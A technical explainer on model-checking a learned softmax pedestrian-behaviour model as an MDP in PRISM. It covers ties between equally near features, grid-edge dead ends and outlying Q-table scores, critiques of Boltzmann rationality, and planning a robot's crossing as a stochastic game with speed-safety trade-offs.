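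The first step depends only on distance. If one obstacle is one cell behind a person and another is two cells ahead, the one ahead has no effect on their next movement because the one behind is nearer. Junges and colleagues call this nearest-feature assumption strong, but they keep it because it reduces the number of hidden parameters that a learning method has to estimate. They note that their translation also works for models in which several features of the same type affect movement.

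A movement with a score of minus infinity gets probability 0, and the probabilities of the others are rescaled to sum to 1 in the same proportions. For example, if the scores give left, straight and right probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the edge of the grid rules out left, then straight gets 0.875 and right gets 0.125. The learned scores don't reflect the edge in advance, so the modelled person does nothing to avoid the edge until a movement would cross it.

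A person in the westernmost column who faces west can move only southwest, west or northwest, and all three moves lead off the grid. The program then discards the set of scores, which leaves the state without an action, and the run can't continue. A person who hasn't reached the target by then never will, so these dead ends lower the reachability probabilities.

Taken literally, the published definition leaves no actions once the obstacles, litter or waypoints run out, because it requires combinations of one of each. The natural fix for this small gap is to let a task with no remaining features contribute zero to every score. All valid movements would then be equally likely once every feature had disappeared.

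### Two obstacles at the same distance

In the running example, the person has just passed $f_1$ and stands at (2,1), facing north. The nearest waypoint is $f_2$, one cell ahead, and the nearest piece of litter is $f_8$. The nearest obstacle is ambiguous because $f_5$, one column to the right and two rows ahead, and $f_6$, two columns to the left and one row ahead, are both $\sqrt5\approx 2.24$ cells away. The tables give them different scores because $f_5$ is about 26 degrees to the right and $f_6$ is about 63 degrees to the left.

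The weights are 0.414 for avoiding obstacles, 0.215 for collecting litter and 0.369 for following the path.

| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance scores for $f_5$ | 0 | −0.67 | −0.32 |
| Avoidance scores for $f_6$ | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Litter scores for $f_8$ | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Path scores for $f_2$ | 0 | 1.14 | 0 |
| Weighted sum if $f_5$ counts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Weighted sum if $f_6$ counts | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.43 |

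For instance, the score for going straight if $f_5$ counts is $0.414\times(-0.67)+0.215\times2.4+0.369\times1.14\approx0.66$. The preprint reports almost the same sums but labels them with the wrong features. The labels in the table follow from the positions on the map.

The litter has the largest scores but has little effect on the choice between left and straight, because its scores for those two movements differ by only 0.1, or about 0.02 after weighting. Most of the preference for going straight comes from the waypoint. The obstacle $f_5$ offsets about two thirds of the waypoint's contribution, and $f_6$ offsets almost none of it.

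Softmax then gives these probabilities:

| Temperature | Obstacle that counts | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | $f_5$ | 0.164 | 0.830 | 0.007 |
| 0.075 | $f_6$ | 0.005 | 0.994 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | $f_5$ | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | $f_6$ | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

At the lower temperature, which Junges and colleagues used when reporting the sizes of their models, the person enters the cell of a robot standing at (1,2) on the next step with a probability of either 0.164 or 0.005. These differ by a factor of about 36, and the learned model gives no reason to prefer either. At a temperature of 0.5 the factor is only 1.4, because the extra randomness removes much of the obstacles' influence. The ambiguity would also matter little at temperatures very close to zero, because going straight has the highest score in both cases, so the person would almost always do it.

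### One action for each possible set of scores

The behaviour MDP keeps both distributions. The state has two actions, one for each obstacle the person might respond to, and the model gives no probability for choosing between them. Each action specifies which features the person responds to and is written as a set of three features, such as $\{f_5,f_8,f_2\}$. Going left, straight or right is the random outcome of an action, not the action itself. If two obstacles and two waypoints tied at once, there would be four actions.

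This arrangement fits the input language of PRISM, the model checker that Junges and colleagues used. A PRISM model consists largely of commands. Each command has a guard, which is a condition on the current state, followed by the possible updates and their probabilities. In simplified form, the two commands for the example could be written like this:

```
[] x=2 & y=1 & o=2 & !b1 & b2 & b8 & b5 ->
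     0.1636:(x'=1)&(y'=2)&(o'=3)
   + 0.8297:(y'=2)&(b2'=false)
   + 0.0067:(x'=3)&(y'=2)&(o'=1);

[] x=2 & y=1 & o=2 & !b1 & b2 & b8 & b6 ->
     0.0046:(x'=1)&(y'=2)&(o'=3)
   + 0.9942:(y'=2)&(b2'=false)
   + 0.0012:(x'=3)&(y'=2)&(o'=1);
```

The variable `o` is the heading in steps of 45 degrees, with 1 for northeast, 2 for north and 3 for northwest. Each `b` variable is true while the feature with the same number remains. The probabilities have four decimals because PRISM reports an error if they don't add up to one, and the three-decimal values for $f_5$ add up to 1.001.

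The guards differ only in their last condition. If the person has already run over $f_6$, only the first command applies, and the person's behaviour is purely random. If both obstacles remain, both guards are true. PRISM treats overlapping guards in an MDP as a nondeterministic choice between the two distributions, so the modeller doesn't have to find ties and handle them separately.

Exact ties in distance would almost never occur between objects on a real pavement, but they are common on a grid because few distances are possible. In the running example, with all three obstacles in place, obstacles tie for nearest in three of the 25 cells. Waypoints can also tie. Suppose a person misses $f_1$ and enters the cell of $f_2$ diagonally from (1,1). The waypoint $f_2$ disappears, leaving the person one cell from $f_3$, to the north, and one cell from $f_1$, to the south. How the tie is broken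 determines whether the path draws them onward to $f_3$ or back to $f_1$.

A tie between two equally distant obstacles makes no difference if both are far away. The avoidance tables have equal values in their columns for large distances, so faraway obstacles don't affect the modelled person. Both obstacles produce the same scores, and the program can treat them as one case.

### Missing data

Recordings can also leave a state without reliable scores, perhaps because too few people in the experiment, or none, walked with an obstacle at a certain angle and distance. Junges and colleagues propose handling this the same way as ties, by giving the state several possible sets of scores and one action for each. Their case study includes only the ties, and the preprint describes missing data as an extension that would add more nondeterminism.

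Suppose few recordings support the −0.67 in the avoidance scores for $f_5$, and both −0.3 and −1 seem possible. At a temperature of 0.075, the person has a 2% chance of going left if the score is −0.3 and a 54% chance if it is −1. The MDP would contain an action for each value, and checking it would show whether the uncertainty changes the answer to the engineer's question. Listing a few candidate values is the simplest approach, and other methods accept an interval for each uncertain quantity.

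When obstacles tie, the model can reasonably leave the choice open in each state, because a person may react to one obstacle in one cell and another in the next. An uncertain table entry, however, has one correct value, which many states use. An ordinary MDP doesn't link the actions in those states, so a strategy can use −0.3 in one cell and −1 in the next. The computed minimum and maximum still cover the case where one of the candidate values is correct throughout, but the range may be wider than the missing data justify.

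### Breaking ties by rule

A modeller can break ties between features with a rule. Junges and colleagues choose the feature with the smallest angle from the person's heading, or the one on the left if the angles are also equal. If nothing else is nondeterministic, the person's behaviour becomes a Markov chain. Adding a robot produces an MDP instead of a stochastic game, which makes larger scenes manageable.

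No data support the rule, but its first half is plausible, since people probably respond more to what is in front of them than to what is beside them. In the running example, it selects $f_5$, at 26 degrees, over $f_6$, at 63 degrees. For the person who missed $f_1$ and now faces northeast, it selects the waypoint ahead.

The rule is one of the strategies that the full MDP allows, so the probability computed with it always lies between the full model's minimum and maximum, but it can be anywhere in that range. In the running example, if the robot is at (1,2), the rule gives a 0.164 chance that the person enters the robot's cell, which is the more cautious of the two estimates. If the robot is at (2,2), the rule gives 0.830, although the probability could be as high as 0.994.

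The preference for the left has even less support, and it can matter more. For example, suppose a person at (2,1) faces north, with a waypoint at (2,2), no litter, and obstacles at (1,3) and (3,3), which are equally far away and at equal angles. With the published weights and table entries and a temperature of 0.075, the rule selects the left obstacle and gives the person a 0.07% chance of stepping left. If the right obstacle counts instead, the chance is 12.6%. A planner that relied on the rule would treat the cell to the person's left as almost perfectly safe, and only the full MDP would show otherwise.

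Part of that difference comes from the tables. The avoidance score for going straight is −0.28 when the obstacle is on the left and −0.67 when it is at the same distance and angle on the right. People may prefer one side, but the gap between these scores could also come from noise in the learned values.

### Adding up every object

Ties result from the nearest-feature assumption, so they don't arise in the later model of Zhang and colleagues, which sums the contributions of all objects. With a complete set of fitted values, each state of the behaviour MDP has only one action.

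Adding contributions can also produce behaviour outside the range that the ties allow. In the scene with an obstacle on each side, the probability of stepping right is 1.7% if only the left obstacle counts and 2.2% if only the right one does. Adding the avoidance scores of both obstacles raises it to 10.4%, because both make going straight less attractive and stepping right has a better score than stepping left. If the tie is kept as nondeterminism, the range between minimum and maximum therefore covers a person who reacts to either obstacle, but not one who reacts to both.

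Adding up the contributions of all objects has a drawback, because each transition now depends on every remaining object. In the running example, $f_7$ at (0,4) is farther away than $f_5$ and $f_6$, so the nearest-feature model ignores it while either of them remains. Under the formula of Zhang and colleagues, it always has some effect. With their average obstacle values for the combined task (a reward of −0.42 and a discount factor of 0.68 per cell), a temperature of 0.075 and no other tasks, the person steps left with a probability of 0.12 while $f_7$ remains and 0.24 once it is gone. The values come from a different experiment and the temperature is borrowed, so the figures only illustrate the size of the effect.

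If movement depends on all remaining objects instead of only the nearest ones, the number of possible states doesn't change, because the state already lists the remaining features, but the description of the transitions grows. With the nearest-feature rule, each command identifies one obstacle, one piece of litter and one waypoint and checks that nothing nearer remains, so the number of commands for each position and heading is at most the product of the three counts. The virtual room has 12 targets and 12 obstacles, which gives at most 144 combinations of nearest target and nearest obstacle. If all objects count, every set of remaining objects can have its own distribution, and there are $2^{24}$ such sets, or about 16.8 million, not counting waypoints.

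A modeller could shorten the description by ignoring distant obstacles, since an obstacle ten cells away has only about 2% of the influence it would have at distance zero. Distant waypoints on the path can't be ignored in the same way, because a waypoint ten cells away still has more than half of its full influence.

More recent learned models need still more information. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) trains a pedestrian model that predicts a sequence of movements from the recent positions and velocities of everyone in the scene. A cell, a heading and a list of remaining objects no longer determine what such a pedestrian does next, so the state would have to include the recent movements of every person nearby. Because positions and velocities vary continuously, the modeller would also have to round them to get a finite list of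 states.

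## What checking the human model revealed

Junges and colleagues checked the behaviour MDP on its own before adding a robot. Any fault in how the modelled person walks would carry over into a robot's plan, and faults are easier to find when nothing else is moving.

### Crossing a grid of 20 by 20 cells

The test scene had two pieces of litter, two obstacles and seven waypoints, with a target area on the far side. The modelled person's only task was to follow the waypoints. Junges and colleagues computed the minimum and maximum probability of reaching the target area. They first varied the temperature, with no step limit and with a limit of 30 steps, and then varied the step limit at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.5.

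At low temperatures, most runs reach the target. As the temperature rises, the waypoints lose their influence and the probability of reaching the target drops quickly. Most runs need more than 30 steps, and at low temperature most arrive within 60. The minimum and maximum differ significantly unless the temperature is high.

Thirty steps is more than a person needs to get between any two cells of this grid. A diagonal move counts as one step, so about 20 steps are enough, plus a few for turning. The modelled person can't stop, so any extra steps are spent walking a detour.

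Without a step limit, the chance that the person wanders forever is zero, because softmax gives every valid movement a positive probability. The person therefore either reaches the target area or gets stuck in a dead end at the edge of the grid. The probability of never arriving equals the probability of getting stuck first, so the drop in the probability of arriving at high temperatures comes entirely from people who walk into the edge.

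### Wavy walks

Junges and colleagues conclude that the modelled person most likely walks in wavy lines, and they attribute this to the reward. The person is rewarded for visiting a waypoint but not penalised for walking in circles on the way there, so the model does not represent progress.

Discounting is only a weak substitute for one. With the path discount factor of 0.94 from the virtual-room experiment, a one-step delay lowers the value of a waypoint worth 1 by at most 0.06. At a temperature of 0.5, that difference makes the direct movement only about 13% more probable than the one that wastes a step, but at 0.05 it makes it more than three times as probable. These values come from a different model, but they illustrate why the waves depend on temperature.

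This fault lies in the behavioural assumption, and it can make a robot too bold as well as too timid. For example, a robot might plan to cross the far end of the walkway 20 steps from now. The model predicts few people there by then, but a real person who walks straight would just be arriving. The model also assigns too much probability to the cells beside the path, so the robot avoids places where it would rarely meet anyone.

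Junges and colleagues suggest repairing the model by going back to the 2013 design, in which the person follows a line and is penalized for leaving it. That should straighten the walks, but if only sideways distance is penalized, the person can still walk back and forth along the line without penalty. A small penalty for every step would fix this. Either change alters the Q-tables, so engineers would need to refit the weights. They could then compare the checker's computed crossing times with those in the original recordings, without a new experiment.

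### Stuck at the edge

Because the Q-tables ignore borders, the probability of leaving the grid is substantial in many cases, according to Junges and colleagues.

A person gets stuck when they reach the edge facing it directly. If they are facing west, one column from the western edge and far from any corner, going straight leads to a dead end, while turning to either side brings them to the edge facing diagonally, so they can continue along it. At a very high temperature, each of the three movements has a probability of about 1/3, so about a third of such approaches end the walk.

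Most of this fault comes from the discretisation, since the edge of the map is often just where the engineer stopped drawing. The fault can make a robot look safer than it is, because a run that stops at the edge contains no later collision. Every person who gets stuck early therefore lowers the computed crash probability.

The right fix depends on what the edge represents. If it is a wall, it needs its own feature type and table, learned from people walking near walls. If it is open ground, the person should be able to walk off the map into a "left the scene" state, perhaps with some chance of coming back. In both cases the engineer can use the checker to compute the probability of a dead end as a separate property. If that probability is large, the other results for the scene mean little.

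### How ties add up over a walk

The third flaw is that the model's behaviour depends on how ties between equally near features are resolved. Junges and colleagues call the resulting difference "potentially huge" in their 2016 preprint and "potentially significant" in the 2018 paper. The experiment probably understates this difference. If following only the waypoints means that obstacles and litter have no weight, then ties between obstacles or pieces of litter have no effect, and the whole gap between minimum and maximum comes from ties between waypoints.

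A modest difference in one step can become a large one over a walk. In the earlier example of two equally distant obstacles, the person goes straight with a probability of 0.83 if the right-hand obstacle counts and 0.994 if the left-hand one does, at a temperature of 0.075. If the same tie recurred at five steps in a row, the probability of going straight every time would be

$$0.83^5\approx0.39\qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.994^5\approx0.97.$$

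The difference grows from 16 percentage points to 58. At a temperature of 0.5, the corresponding probabilities are about 0.02 and 0.05, because the modelled person rarely walks straight for five steps under either resolution of the tie. This is consistent with the narrow gap at high temperatures. A narrow gap may therefore mean only that the modelled person moves too randomly for the tie to matter.

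The deeper cause is the assumption that only the nearest feature affects the person's movement. A finer grid would have fewer exact ties, which would bring the minimum and maximum closer together, but the person's behaviour would still switch abruptly at the line midway between the obstacles. In the example, moving one obstacle by a few centimetres would switch the chance of a step to the left between 16.4% and 0.5%. A robot's sensors and map can't be trusted to locate obstacles that precisely, so the single number from the finer grid would be more misleading than the range from the coarse one.

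A better repair is to treat obstacles as tied whenever their distances differ by less than the measurement error. Summing over all objects, as in the later model of Zhang and colleagues, removes the switch. If neither is practical, the checker can still help researchers choose new experiments. Junges and colleagues point out that the strategies that produce the minimum and maximum show where the ties have the largest effect, and researchers could record people in those situations first.

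### Outlying scores

Junges and colleagues also report unexpected outliers in the Q-tables, which cause odd behaviour in some configurations. They don't list the outliers, but the fragment of the avoidance tables in the preprint contains several candidates.

| Position of the obstacle | Distance in cells | Score for going straight | Score for turning right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | up to 1 | −0.40 | −0.88 |
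| Straight ahead | 1 to 2 | −1.00 | −1.30 |
| Straight ahead | 2 to 3 | −1.12 | −0.04 |
| 45 to 90 degrees to the left | up to 1 | 0 | −0.96 |
| 45 to 90 degrees to the right | up to 1 | 0 | −0.50 |

When an obstacle is one cell straight ahead, turning right has a lower score than going straight, even though going straight means walking into the obstacle. With the published avoidance weight of 0.414 and a temperature of 0.075, avoidance alone makes the collision about 14 times as probable as the right turn. The person could still go round the obstacle if turning left had a high score, but nearly always on the same side.

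The penalty for going straight also shrinks as the obstacle gets closer, from −1.12 to −0.40, though one would expect it to grow. The last two rows are odd as well, because turning right, away from an obstacle on the left, scores worse than turning right towards one on the right.

These look like faults in the learning. People who avoid obstacles seldom have one directly in front of them, so there may be little data behind those entries, although the preprint doesn't establish the cause. The faults could have serious consequences for a robot if the model represents it as another obstacle, because a strategy that is optimal for the model will use any entry that helps the robot, including a spurious one. If the tables give a very low probability that people turn right at close range, the robot will learn to pass on that side.

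One remedy is to restrict the shape of the scores. In the formula of Zhang and colleagues, an obstacle's penalty always shrinks with distance. With their average values for the combined task, stepping into the obstacle scores −0.42 and passing diagonally beside it scores −0.29, so stepping into it correctly scores lower. However, the restriction also rules out any real asymmetry between left and right. Modellers who want to keep the tables can give doubtful entries several candidate values, as with missing data. Junges and colleagues also wanted to test how sensitive the results are to each entry, but the tools available in 2016 handled only rational functions, not the exponentials in softmax.

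### One temperature for every situation

The remaining flaw is in softmax itself. Junges and colleagues call a single softmax without memory a rough estimate of human variability, and they think it quite likely that the model contains behaviour that contradicts experimenters' observations. They don't give a computed example, so evidence against softmax has to come from other sources.

One problem is that the model uses the same softmax temperature everywhere. Suppose that people in open space choose between two movements with scores 0.1 apart, and take the lower-scoring one 40% of the time. Softmax reproduces this at a temperature of about 0.25. At that temperature, a movement that scores 0.5 below the alternative, such as a step into an obstacle, still has a 12% chance. People who wander in open space may be very careful near obstacles, but one temperature can't represent both habits unless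 the scores near obstacles are much further apart.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces the constant with a function of the state. Roboticists usually call a softmax model of human choice "Boltzmann rationality", and its coefficient $\beta$ is the inverse of the temperature. A state-dependent $\beta$ is easy to verify because the program that builds the MDP already applies softmax separately in each state. The number of states stays the same. Fitting the function is harder because the data must determine many temperatures instead of one. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) instead estimates $\beta$ while the robot watches the person.

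### Similar options

Softmax also makes a strong assumption about how options compete. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, shows how much follows from it. Suppose the odds between two movements depend only on the difference between their scores, so that $p_a/p_b=\psi(x_a-x_b)$ for some function $\psi$. Other available movements then have no effect on these odds, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three movements, the odds of $a$ against $b$ multiplied by the odds of $b$ against $c$ must equal the odds of $a$ against $c$, which means that

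$$\psi(d_1)\,\psi(d_2)=\psi(d_1+d_2).$$

If a higher score must also mean a higher probability, the only solutions are $\psi(d)=e^{\beta d}$ with $\beta>0$, which give softmax. Pitis offers this as a rule for designing artificial agents and doesn't claim that people obey it. For a model of people, the result lets us assess softmax by testing whether their choices satisfy independence.

The behaviour MDP relies on independence whenever the edge of the grid rules out a movement. For example, a person with an obstacle straight ahead might go left with probability 0.45, right with 0.45 and straight with 0.10. If the edge blocks the left, softmax rescales the other probabilities, and the chance of walking into the obstacle rises from 0.10 to 0.18. But a person who first decides whether to go round the obstacle and then picks a side would go right with probability 0.90, and the chance of a collision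 would stay at 0.10. Researchers could distinguish the two by blocking the left side of an obstacle in a real walkway and seeing whether the ratio of right turns to straight steps changes. Pitis proposes the same kind of check for artificial agents.

Near-duplicates are the best-known difficulty. If ten options are almost identical, one is different and all eleven have the same score, softmax gives the ten a combined probability of about 91%. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested whether this happens when people choose routes. They recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed an attention check, and showed the rest a small map with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw one good route on each side of the obstacle, and 47.5% of them chose the left one. The other group saw the same left route but three similar routes on the right. If the three right-hand routes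 are each as attractive as the original one, softmax predicts that the share choosing left will fall to

$$\frac{0.475}{0.475+3\times0.525}\approx0.23.$$

In fact, 41% chose left. Bobu and colleagues' own model divides each route's softmax weight by a measure of how many similar routes exist,

$$p(\xi)\propto\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi,\bar\xi)\,d\bar\xi},$$

where $R(\xi)$ is the reward of route $\xi$ and $s$ measures the similarity of two routes. It treats the three right-hand routes as roughly one option and predicts 47.5%. The observed share differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from this one.

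The evidence is only suggestive. Just 37 people saw the four good routes, so the 41% is compatible with a true share between about 26% and 57%. The significance test also treats the 47.5% from the first group as exact. Allowing for sampling error in that group, the softmax prediction could be between about 14% and 36%, which overlaps with the range for the observed share. Participants also picked a route drawn on a screen, and Bobu and colleagues call for studies in more realistic settings.

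Still, the result is relevant to the earlier choice between a corridor with one route to the exit and a fork with two. The maximum-entropy model gives the fork a probability of 2/3 because it counts each route separately. The experiment suggests this is too high if the two routes are nearly the same. The problem can also arise in single steps if a modeller divides the headings more finely. Splitting one of three equally good movements into two near-copies raises that direction's probability from 1/3 to 1/2, although nothing about the person has changed.

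### A test on pedestrians near automated vehicles

Al-Haideri and Farooq (2026), in *From GEV to ResLogit*, tested softmax on the next steps of real pedestrians. They used 2,693 one-second decisions from two public datasets of encounters with automated vehicles. Each decision was one of nine movements, which combined a speed (slower, the same or faster) with a direction (left, unchanged or right). The inputs included the distance to the vehicle and measures of collision risk from the front and rear.

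They compared plain softmax with four models that let neighbouring movements compete more closely with each other, and with ResLogit, in which a small neural network corrects the scores before softmax. The table below shows how well each model fit 1,850 training decisions. The right-hand column converts the average log-likelihood into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the movement the pedestrian made.

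| Model | Average log-likelihood | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for all nine movements | −2.197 | 11.1% |
| Plain softmax | −2.147 | 11.7% |
| Best of the four neighbour models | −2.137 | 11.8% |
| ResLogit | −1.716 | 18.0% |

Plain softmax was barely better than assigning equal chances, and allowing for similar neighbours hardly helped. ResLogit did much better, but it also received the distance and direction to the pedestrian's destination, which the other models lacked. That destination was the pedestrian's last recorded position, which a robot can't know in advance. Al-Haideri and Farooq credit the learned corrections for the improvement, but their test can't separate the effect of the corrections from that of the extra information.

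They also give two values for ResLogit's AIC, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters and is better when lower. The lower value, 6,366, is based on eight parameters. The higher one, 6,690, matches a count of 170, which includes those eight and the entries in the network's two nine-by-nine matrices. The higher value is therefore fairer, and it is still better than the best neighbour model's 7,924. ResLogit's top prediction was right for 32% of new decisions from the same sources, compared with 36% in training, so the improvement isn't just memorisation.

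ResLogit still ends with a softmax, but each corrected score depends on the original scores of all nine movements, so the odds between two movements can change when a third becomes more attractive. A checker could use these probabilities like any others if the state included the network's inputs. For short steps on a coarse grid, poor scores seem to be a bigger problem than the softmax formula that converts them. Near-duplicate options are probably a greater concern for models that assign probabilities to whole routes.

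### Habits

Softmax treats each departure from the best movement as an independent random error, but much human error follows a pattern. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a commuter who can take three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. A softmax model that knows the commuter's goal still predicts route B with high confidence on the fifth day, because under that model the next choice depends only on the current state.

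Their alternative applies the exponential rule to whole policies, where a policy $\pi$ says how a person acts in every state:

$$p(\pi)\propto e^{\beta J(\pi)}.$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of following $\pi$. Each person keeps one policy, so every observed choice is evidence about later ones. After a person takes route A for four days, policies that choose route A have most of the probability.

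Laidlaw and Dragan compared the two models on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players prepare and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the ordinary softmax model was no more accurate than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as one trained on many recordings of human play, although it learned about each player only from one game of less than three minutes. The result shows that softmax can fail badly even when the modeller knows exactly what people are trying to achieve, though walking down a pavement is very different from cooking in a video game and gives people fewer ways to be consistently inefficient.

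People also showed stable habits in a simpler task. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), 120 people in each of two conditions repeatedly chose between two roads after a report on how crowded each had been. The share of rounds in which a person took the previously less crowded road had standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.27 in the two conditions, compared with the study's reference value of 0.09, which is about what chance alone would produce if everyone had the same tendency. People's shares in one half of the session predicted those in the other half, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.81. A model that used the same softmax for everyone would miss most of this variation.

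*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) raises the same objection about language model training. It criticises using a fixed $\beta$ to model people's choices between outputs, because this treats systematic bias as uniform random noise.

Some evidence supports softmax as an approximation. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses older experiments in which people judged probabilities. A logit model (another name for softmax) fitted the subjects' various decision rules well and predicted how their choices would change when the experimenters changed the design. But the paper concludes that the model only approximates a more complicated thought process. An approximation may be enough to predict average behaviour, but a safety check often concerns a rare sequence of choices by one person.

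Suppose half of people always pass obstacles on the left and the other half always pass on the right. A memoryless model fitted to everyone gives each side a probability of 0.5 at every obstacle, which is correct for any single obstacle. But over five obstacles, it puts the probability that a person passes all of them on the right at $0.5^5$, or about 3%, when the true figure is 50%. A robot travelling down the right-hand side would meet such people far more often than the model predicts. Because the model ignores earlier choices, it also gives the robot no reason to watch which side a person chose at the first obstacle, although in this example that choice reveals all the others.

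Modellers can add memory to an MDP by putting it into the state. Recording the side on which the person last passed an obstacle takes a variable with three values (left, right or none yet), which at most triples the number of states. The transition probabilities would then have to come from data on consecutive choices. A modeller could instead give each person a fixed type at the start, such as "passes on the left", which only doubles the number of states. This works for analysing the person alone, but it causes a problem when a robot is added, because a strategy in an ordinary MDP may depend on everything in the state, including the person's type. The checker would then compute a guarantee that assumes the robot knows the person's type before seeing them move.

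## Planning the robot's moves as a stochastic game

Once a robot shares the grid with the modelled person, the behaviour MDP becomes part of a planning problem. Junges and colleagues use a simple robot that can turn 90 degrees left or right on the spot or move one cell forward. A state of the combined model consists of the person's state, the robot's cell, the robot's heading and a flag that shows whose turn it is. On an 8 by 8 grid, adding the robot and the turn flag can multiply the number of states by up to $64\times4\times2=512$.

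### The rules of the game

The robot and the person take turns. On the robot's turn, the planner chooses one of the three actions. On the person's turn, there is usually no choice to make, and the model draws the next step at random from the softmax probabilities of left, straight and right. If two features tie for nearest, the second player first picks which one counts as nearest.

The second player can select the distribution that makes a collision more likely, but only where the learned model allows more than one. It can't simply send the person into the robot. If it could, it would do so at every opportunity, and few robots could guarantee a crossing.

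The robot has no action for standing still, so it waits by turning. To wait and then continue in the same direction, it must turn away and back, which takes two actions. Moving over one column takes three (turn, forward, turn back), whereas the person can do it in one diagonal step. The robot in this example always executes the planned action, but the method works with any robot MDP on the same grid, such as one for a robot whose wheels sometimes slip.

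If the scene produces no ties, or the modeller breaks them by rule, the second player has no decisions to make. The game then reduces to an MDP, and the planner only has to maximise.

### Why the robot moves first

Real people and robots move at the same time, but in a turn-based model, whoever moves later in a round has seen the other's move. Junges and colleagues let the robot move first so its strategy can't depend on the step the person is about to take. The second player still sees the robot's move before resolving a tie.

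A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the robot must enter either the cell to the person's left or the one to their right, and two obstacles tie. The person steps left with probability 0.9 if one obstacle counts, or right with probability 0.9 if the other does, and otherwise goes straight.

- If the robot moves first, the second player picks the obstacle that sends the person towards it, and the robot is safe with probability 0.1.
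- If both choose at once, the robot can toss a coin, which makes it safe with probability $0.5\times0.1+0.5\times1=0.55$.
- If the person moves first, the robot sees the step and takes the other cell, so it is always safe.

Letting the robot move first therefore gives a pessimistic answer. The answer becomes less pessimistic as the model leaves less of the person's movement unspecified. If the person ignores the robot and there are no ties, the probabilities for the person's next step don't depend on the robot's last move.

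In *Robust Motion Planning and Safety Benchmarking in Human Workspaces*, Lo, Alkoby and Stone object to turn-taking models because they assume that people know the robot's next move. This is a serious fault when forecasting what people will do, but it is tolerable when computing a worst-case bound, since the extra knowledge only helps the opponent.

Games with simultaneous choices avoid the problem but are harder to solve. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends the model checker PRISM-games to simultaneous games whose probabilities are uncertain. A pedestrian model could use that extension, at least for small scenes.

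Taking turns also changes which movements count as crashes. If a robot and a person facing each other moved simultaneously, they could swap cells without ever sharing one, and a check for shared cells would miss the collision. With alternating moves, one of them has to enter the other's cell first. But a robot directly behind a person can't enter the cell the person is about to leave, although doing so would often be harmless.

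### One decision

In the running example, the person stands at (2,1), faces north and is equally far from two obstacles, $f_5$ and $f_6$. The person's next cell will be (1,2), (2,2) or (3,2). Suppose the robot is beside the person, also facing north, and the temperature is 0.075. The earlier probabilities give the chance that no crash occurs during the person's next step.

| Robot's position and action | Safe if $f_5$ counts | Safe if $f_6$ counts | Guaranteed |
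|---|---|---|---|
| At (1,1), moves forward to (1,2) | 0.836 | 0.995 | 0.836 |
| At (3,1), moves forward to (3,2) | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.993 |
| At (1,1) or (3,1), turns on the spot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The person's right is the safer side because $f_5$ is to the right and the nearest litter is to the left. On the left, moving forward guarantees only a 0.836 probability of staying safe. Turning on the spot is completely safe for this step because the person can't reach either of the robot's starting cells, but it uses up a step.

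Whether waiting is worth the time depends on the rest of the crossing. Suppose the robot on the left has a 0.98 chance of finishing in time if it goes forward and survives this step, and a 0.85 chance if it waits. Going forward then guarantees only a $0.836\times0.98\approx0.82$ chance, which is less than 0.85, so the robot should wait. A planner that assumes the favourable case would calculate about 0.98 for going forward, and one that assumes even odds would calculate about 0.90, so both would go, as in the earlier wait-or-go example.

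These figures are sensitive to small changes in the scores. The 2016 preprint gives the summed scores to two decimals, and with those the guaranteed probability is 0.851 instead of 0.836. The scores differ by less than 0.01, but at a temperature of 0.075 that is enough to cause this change.

For larger scenes, the preprint also uses a shortcut in which the robot chooses how ties are resolved as well as its own actions. This turns the game into an MDP in which robot and person form a coalition. In the example, the robot would choose 0.995. The result is an upper limit on what any strategy could achieve, so it can prove that a requirement can't be met, but not that the robot meets it.

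Breaking ties by rule happens to give the cautious figure of 0.836 here, but it can hide a risk in other scenes, as shown earlier.

### Speed against safety

Junges and colleagues considered a robot on an 8 by 8 grid with two obstacles, two pieces of litter and three waypoints. They computed the trade-off between reaching the other side without a crash within 10 steps and doing so within 30. The best strategy for the 10-step objective has a 92% probability of achieving it and a 93% probability of achieving the 30-step objective. A slower strategy has a 90% probability of success within 10 steps and 99% within 30.

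A crossing that succeeds within 10 steps also succeeds within 30, so the percentages can be split into separate outcomes.

| Outcome per 100 crossings | Fast strategy | Patient strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives safely within 10 steps | 92 | 90 |
| Arrives safely in steps 11 to 30 | 1 | 9 |
| Crashes or hasn't arrived after 30 steps | 7 | 1 |

Giving up two early arrivals per hundred prevents six failures. The fast strategy performs badly after step 10 because its objective counts a crash and a late arrival as equally bad. If the robot is about to miss the deadline, driving at the person in the hope that they step aside can't lower its score. After the deadline, every action scores the same.

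If a step means one robot move and the robot starts at one edge facing the opposite one, it needs seven forward moves to reach it. Ten steps leave only three to spare, enough for one two-turn wait or one change of column, while thirty steps leave 23.

The robot could also toss a coin at the start to choose between the two strategies. This would achieve 91% and 96%. Storm, the model checker used for this analysis, computes the whole Pareto curve, which is the boundary of achievable combinations where no strategy can improve one objective without worsening the other. An engineer who worries mainly about collisions could replace the 30-step objective with a cap on the crash probability and maximise the chance of arriving within 10 steps. That would remove the incentive to gamble near the deadline.

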